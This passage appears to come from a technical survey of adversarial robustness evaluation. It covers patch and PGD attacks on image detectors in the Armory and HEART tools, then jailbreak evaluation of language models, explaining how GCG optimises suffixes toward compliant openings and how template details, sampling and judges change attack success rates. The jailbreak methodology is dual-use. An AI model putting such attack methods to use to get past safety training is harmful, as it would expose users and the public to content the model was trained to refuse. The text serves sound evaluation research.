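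| Input to the detector | JPEG compression | No attack | Robust DPatch, 2,000 iterations | Adversarial Patch, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | No | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Colour | Yes | 0.59 | 0.40 | Not available |
| Colour and depth | No | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Colour and depth | Yes | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Adversarial Patch was much more effective than Robust DPatch with half as many iterations, probably because the two attacks insert the patch into the scene differently. According to the later edition of Armory's scenario guide, Adversarial Patch uses a differentiable calculation, so its gradient can account for lighting and perspective, while Robust DPatch uses a non-differentiable one.

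The second row has no result for the stronger attack because Armory's developers had no differentiable version of JPEG compression for this detector. This is the most important gap in the table, since the defended detector's score of 0.40 reflects only the weaker attack. The colour-and-depth rows suggest that the stronger attack would have brought it close to the undefended detector's 0.05. Athalye and colleagues got around the same problem, a non-differentiable defence, by using an approximate gradient.

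Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* shows a similar gap for a program that tracks several pedestrians at once. The program's score fell from 0.55 to 0.32 under Adversarial Patch with 100 steps of 0.02, but only to 0.48 under Robust DPatch with 1,000 steps of 0.002. If each step changes a pixel value by the full step size, both attacks can move it the same total distance, so the reach test would not have distinguished them.

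JPEG compression raised the satellite classifier's accuracy from 6% to 40% under a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. But Armory's developers computed the pattern on the undefended model and then tested it on the defended one, the same design Carlini had criticized in DeepSec.

A realistic scenario makes the threat model more relevant, since a real attacker could use a printed patch, but the score still depends on how well the attack searches. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in DARPA's 2021 announcement that trust often comes from knowing that a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data has tested a system. The software supplies only the tools and some of the data.

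### HEART, JATIC and MAITE

HEART stands for Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM Research develops it for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that produces test software for military AI projects. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes two other JATIC tools, XAITK and NRTK.

HEART offers a selection of ART's methods. According to HEART's introduction, the selection covers three dimensions: whether an attack could work in the physical world, what kind of change it makes, and whether it needs white-box access. It includes both PGD and the adversarial patch. A smaller set is easier for a test engineer to learn, but it leaves fewer alternatives when an attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness.

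HEART reuses ART's attack code. The user creates an attack in ART and puts it in a HEART wrapper, so the result depends on ART's defaults and on any faults in ART's code.

The wrapper makes the attack compatible with MAITE, a set of shared interfaces for JATIC's tools. MAITE's developers wanted testers to be able to combine models, data and metrics from different sources without writing conversion code each time. The standard defines five types of component:

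- A dataset returns single items, each with an input, a target and metadata.
- A data loader returns those items in batches.
- An augmentation takes a batch, changes it and returns it.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers.

In this scheme, an attack is an augmentation. The tester passes a model, a dataset, a metric and an attack to one function, `evaluate`, and can replace any of them separately. Automatic type checking confirms that the components have the required functions and data types, but it can't detect an ε on the wrong pixel scale or a single iteration where more are needed, because those values still have the correct type.

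### One iteration of PGD on five drone images

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional Pentagon engineer, Amelia, who tests a program that detects objects in drone images. She uses five images to save computing time. Her reference answers are the detector's own confident detections on the unaltered images, so its mAP without an attack is exactly 1, regardless of how accurate the detector is.

She then runs PGD with `eps=0.03`, `eps_step=0.01` and `max_iter=1`. ART starts from the original image by default, so the attack takes one step and uses only a third of the allowed perturbation. This makes it FGSM with an ε of 0.01. The script also sets `norm=2` on HEART's wrapper but leaves ART's PGD at its default, ℓ∞, so a reader could easily mistake it for an ℓ2 attack.

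Even this attack cut mAP from 1 to 0.085, so one step was enough to expose the undefended detector.

Amelia next adds JPEG compression at a quality setting of 25, and mAP under attack rises to 0.274. HEART's tutorial concludes from this that the defended model performs better, which is true only for this attack. The attack uses the undefended detector's gradients. The tutorial says that attacking the whole defended system would be better but isn't possible, because gradients don't pass back through the compression. An attack with more steps or an approximate gradient might remove the improvement.

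The 0.274 score also combines the effects of the attack and the compression. Compression changes the detector's input even when an image hasn't been attacked, and the reference answers come from uncompressed images. Without a score for the defended detector on clean images, we can't tell how much of the drop from 1 is due to the attack.

The last experiment is a patch attack, which the tutorial calls adaptive because compression should have little effect on a strong local pattern. It runs for 50 iterations on one image. HEART returns the altered image and metadata, which here contains the patch and a mask that makes it circular. Another tester could use these to print the same patch or try it on a different detector.

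The tutorial's published code doesn't support its conclusion that the patch works and that the JPEG defence is vulnerable to it. The code never runs a detector on the patched image. It draws boxes computed on the original pictures over the patched one, so the plot can't show any effect of the patch. The attack also targets the undefended detector, so it doesn't test the defence. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same plot and may draw the same wrong conclusion.

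The tutorial is deliberately small and is not an official evaluation, but it shows why recording settings is useful. A reader can see from the script that PGD took one step, that the attack ignored the defence and that the boxes came from the wrong images.

### Status in 2026

The original Armory is no longer in development. Its last code upload was on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Two Six Technologies replaced it with Armory-library, which DARPA and JATIC both funded. Armory's developers describe the new version as a pure Python library that anyone can install with one command. In Armory's *Getting Started*, the user supplies a model and a dataset and takes an attack from ART, and MLflow, a program for recording experiments, logs the settings automatically. The library covers image classification and object detection, a narrower range than the original, which included speech,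 video and poisoning scenarios. Its code was still changing in July 2025.

HEART is more active. Its documentation had reached version 0.7.0 by July 2026, and MAITE's *Explanation* pages were at version 0.8.2 in June. Both HEART and Armory-library still use ART's attacks, and ART had gone almost a year without a release by then.

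## Language models: attack settings and measured robustness

Researchers test language models much as they test image classifiers, by attacking them. The attack is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak works. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that small datasets, undocumented settings and unreliable scoring often make these rates impossible to compare. In one of their tests, a single invisible token changed an attack's success rate by 28 percentage points.

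### Why text is harder to measure than images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can only swap one token for another, and can't change it slightly the way PGD changes a pixel. With a list of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to change one token in a string of 20, and more than 10⁸⁹ possible strings of that length. Gradients help an attacker guess which swaps to try, but they are much less reliable for text than for images.

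Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that image researchers need a limit that preserves the picture's content, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. But a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so an attacker may use any prompt. Without a budget, researchers rank models by how often a set of attacks succeeds or how many iterations the attacks need. These rankings depend on computing effort, which image researchers had deliberately left out of the threat model.

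An image classifier's answer is wrong if it differs from the label. A language model answers in free text, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether the answer is harmful. A judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the measured attack success rate may be too high as well as too low, which weakens the upper-bound argument from image research.

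### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the nearest equivalent of PGD for text. It adds a string of tokens to the request and changes the string step by step to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is". At each step, it uses a gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries a batch of them on the model and keeps the best. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for each request at the default settings. That is about 29 times AutoAttack's minimum for one image, and the network under attack is usually far larger.

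The chosen opening is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, since a model can begin that way and then refuse, or comply with a different opening. Beyer and colleagues measured the probability that various models assigned to such an opening when the request was harmless. Several safety-trained models assigned it an extremely low probability, likely because their training had used similar phrases. GCG may make little progress on these models even if an attack with a different aim would work. For example, R2D2, a model trained against GCG, holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same openings but remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

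### One missing white-space token

Chat models receive each conversation in a template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates the speakers. Llama 2 starts every answer with a white-space token. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, does not add this token to the opening that GCG tries to make the model produce, so the researcher has to insert it. Otherwise, GCG has to make the model start its answer without the white space, which has a very low probability.

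Beyer and colleagues tested the effect on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with the first 100 requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of harmful requests with a standard test procedure. They judged an answer at each iteration and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. After 250 iterations, GCG had succeeded on 91% of the requests with the white-space token and 63% without it. Omitting the token would therefore have raised the share of requests the model appeared to withstand from 9% to 37%. The standard error of this 28-point difference is below six points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

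This mistake is hard to notice because it causes no error message, and the white space often disappears when the software converts tokens back into text.

Other settings had smaller effects. Beyer and colleagues also ran 250 steps of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same number of requests:

| Chat template | Filter for impossible tokens | Number format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
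| Hugging Face | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | From the nanoGCG code | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Also allows unusual characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, lowered the success rate by 30 points. The other differences are less certain. Beyer and colleagues report a 14-point drop for 8-bit weights, but they apparently compared them with the Hugging Face row. With the same template, the drop is six points, about one standard error if the runs were independent.

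The filter is needed because GCG searches over tokens, while a user can only type text. Some token strings can never result from typed text, because the tokenizer would merge neighbouring pieces. An attack that uses such a string is invalid, like an image attack that pushes pixels outside their valid range. Earlier code checked only the added string, so it missed merges between that string and the rest of the prompt. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit paper by some of the same researchers, reports that checking the whole conversation caught 2% more impossible strings and affected 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. On Llama 3.1, however, the stricter filter changed the success rate by only one percentage point.

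### Too few requests

Most sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. For the same 50% success rate on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the interval would run from about 49% to 51%.

Beyer and colleagues show what this means for a published comparison. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that their o1 model was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a chart of results on public datasets:

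| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, automatic judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests refused, human check | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

On these datasets alone, the difference on harmless requests could be due to chance. The human check reduces the difference on harmful requests, which otherwise looks solid, from nearly nine points to two. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's conclusion sound because larger internal datasets support it.

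### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

A judge that was equally strict with every model would shift all the success rates in the same direction and mostly preserve the ranking. To test this, Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge with another popular one, StrongREJECT, on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition of harm would suggest, but the gap was uneven, with reported biases of up to 25 points for particular attacks and 24 points across models. Without human labels for these answers, the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

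Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If α is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and u the share of harmless answers that it flags, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The judge classifies 80% of the answers correctly in both cases, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the 14-point difference.

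*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. But the human labellers saw only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all answers should be higher.

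The paper corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate came last after the correction. This method can only lower a success rate, because it doesn't account for harmful answers that the first judge missed.

### Steps, sampled answers and computation

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could alone change attack success rates by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512.

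Testers also choose how many answers to sample for each request. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and therefore gives the same answer each time. Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated.

For language models, the budget therefore has two main parts: the steps spent improving the prompt and the answers sampled from it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, varied both. They ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and counted a request as broken if StrongREJECT flagged any sampled answer:

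| Model | 5 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

For Llama 2, increasing either the number of steps or the number of answers alone raised the attack success rate to only 4%, but increasing both raised it to 52%. A researcher who increased one setting at a time might have concluded that the model was robust.

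Sampling extra answers also takes much less computation than running more GCG steps. One GCG step takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers, so the 49 additional answers in the second column took about half as much as a single step. On Llama 3.1, those answers raised the success rate by more than an additional 245 steps did.

The ranking of models can also change. With 250 steps and one answer, Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1, but with 50 answers it looks less robust. The eight-point difference in the last column is about 1.5 standard errors, so the reversal is uncertain, but Gemma's apparent advantage has clearly disappeared.

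Sampling more answers resembles restarting PGD, except that the judge can wrongly flag any of the extra answers, whereas extra PGD runs can only find real errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 39% of the time. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking flagged answers by hand, especially for attacks that sample many answers.

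Some published comparisons give attacks unequal budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for GCG. The new method could choose the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified requests and measured 83% success without any jailbreak. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge.

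Steps of different attacks are not equivalent, so Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the arithmetic operations an attack needs on average to reach 50% success. GCG needed 20 trillion on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter version. They conclude that larger models resist gradient attacks better. But one pass through a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation, which accounts for most of the 20-fold increase. GCG's success rate after ten steps, which fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, is better evidence for their conclusion.

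They also ran at most ten steps. They list the required computation as infinite for a model that GCG broke on only 31% of requests within those ten steps. Given the Llama 2 result above, an infinite entry is weak evidence of robustness.

### What the shared toolkits fix

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench after finding at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers. *AdversariaLLM* leaves more choices to the user but records them:

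| | HarmBench | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510, split into 100 for development and 410 for testing | Several existing collections, including HarmBench |
| Answers | Greedy decoding, 512 tokens | Tests every step, with optional repeated sampling |
| Judge | Its own classifiers | 13 judges in a companion package, JudgeZoo |
| Attack budget | Not tracked | Queries, time and arithmetic operations |

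AdversariaLLM counts the computation for finding a prompt separately from the computation for sampling answers. It also stores every token sent to the model, because some templates insert the current date and so change daily. JudgeZoo warns users when their settings for a judge differ from those in the paper that introduced it.

Shared implementations of the same attack can produce different success rates. *AdversariaLLM* reports up to 28% higher success for GCG on Llama 2 than earlier implementations achieved, because of corrections that include one to the white-space token. This may largely be the effect that Beyer and colleagues measured rather than independent confirmation of it.

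Results also differ when software processes prompts of different lengths together. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B should give the same answer whether it processes a prompt alone or in a batch, but with the standard code, only 19% of the 256-token answers matched. AdversariaLLM's code raised this to 71%.

Many researchers still write their own code. Beyer and colleagues blame inflexible and unreliable frameworks, and an academic system that gives little credit for maintaining software. AdversariaLLM works mainly with models whose weights are public, and it does not yet directly support defences added around a model.

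### Can image-style standards work for text?

Rando and colleagues doubt that standard tests can do for language models what RobustBench did for image classifiers. Image researchers made slow progress even though they had a precise limit on the attacker, an objective measure of success and strong automated attacks. Language-model researchers have none of these. Companies can also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test exactly.

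Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, see the same problems but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They want public leaderboards, open models and narrower tasks. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only if the prompt contains a secret trigger. Success can then be measured objectively, without a judge. A working prompt is also known to exist, so a failure means the attack is too weak. Image researchers get a similar check by removing the perturbation budget, but that doesn't work for ordinary jailbreaks, because automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the prompt.

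That weakness is the best argument against simply copying AutoAttack. A fixed set of attacks is useful only if it usually finds the errors that exist, and in early 2025 people were still better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks. That comparison may already be out of date, because AI agents devised stronger attacks in *Claudini*.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow tasks can miss real dangers. Simple rewordings of harmful requests once defeated most leading models, a weakness people discovered after automated attacks had missed it. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined smaller problems for scientific work. They would separately judge research on real-world security, where showing that an attack works can be valuable even if nobody can measure exactly how harmful the model's answer is.
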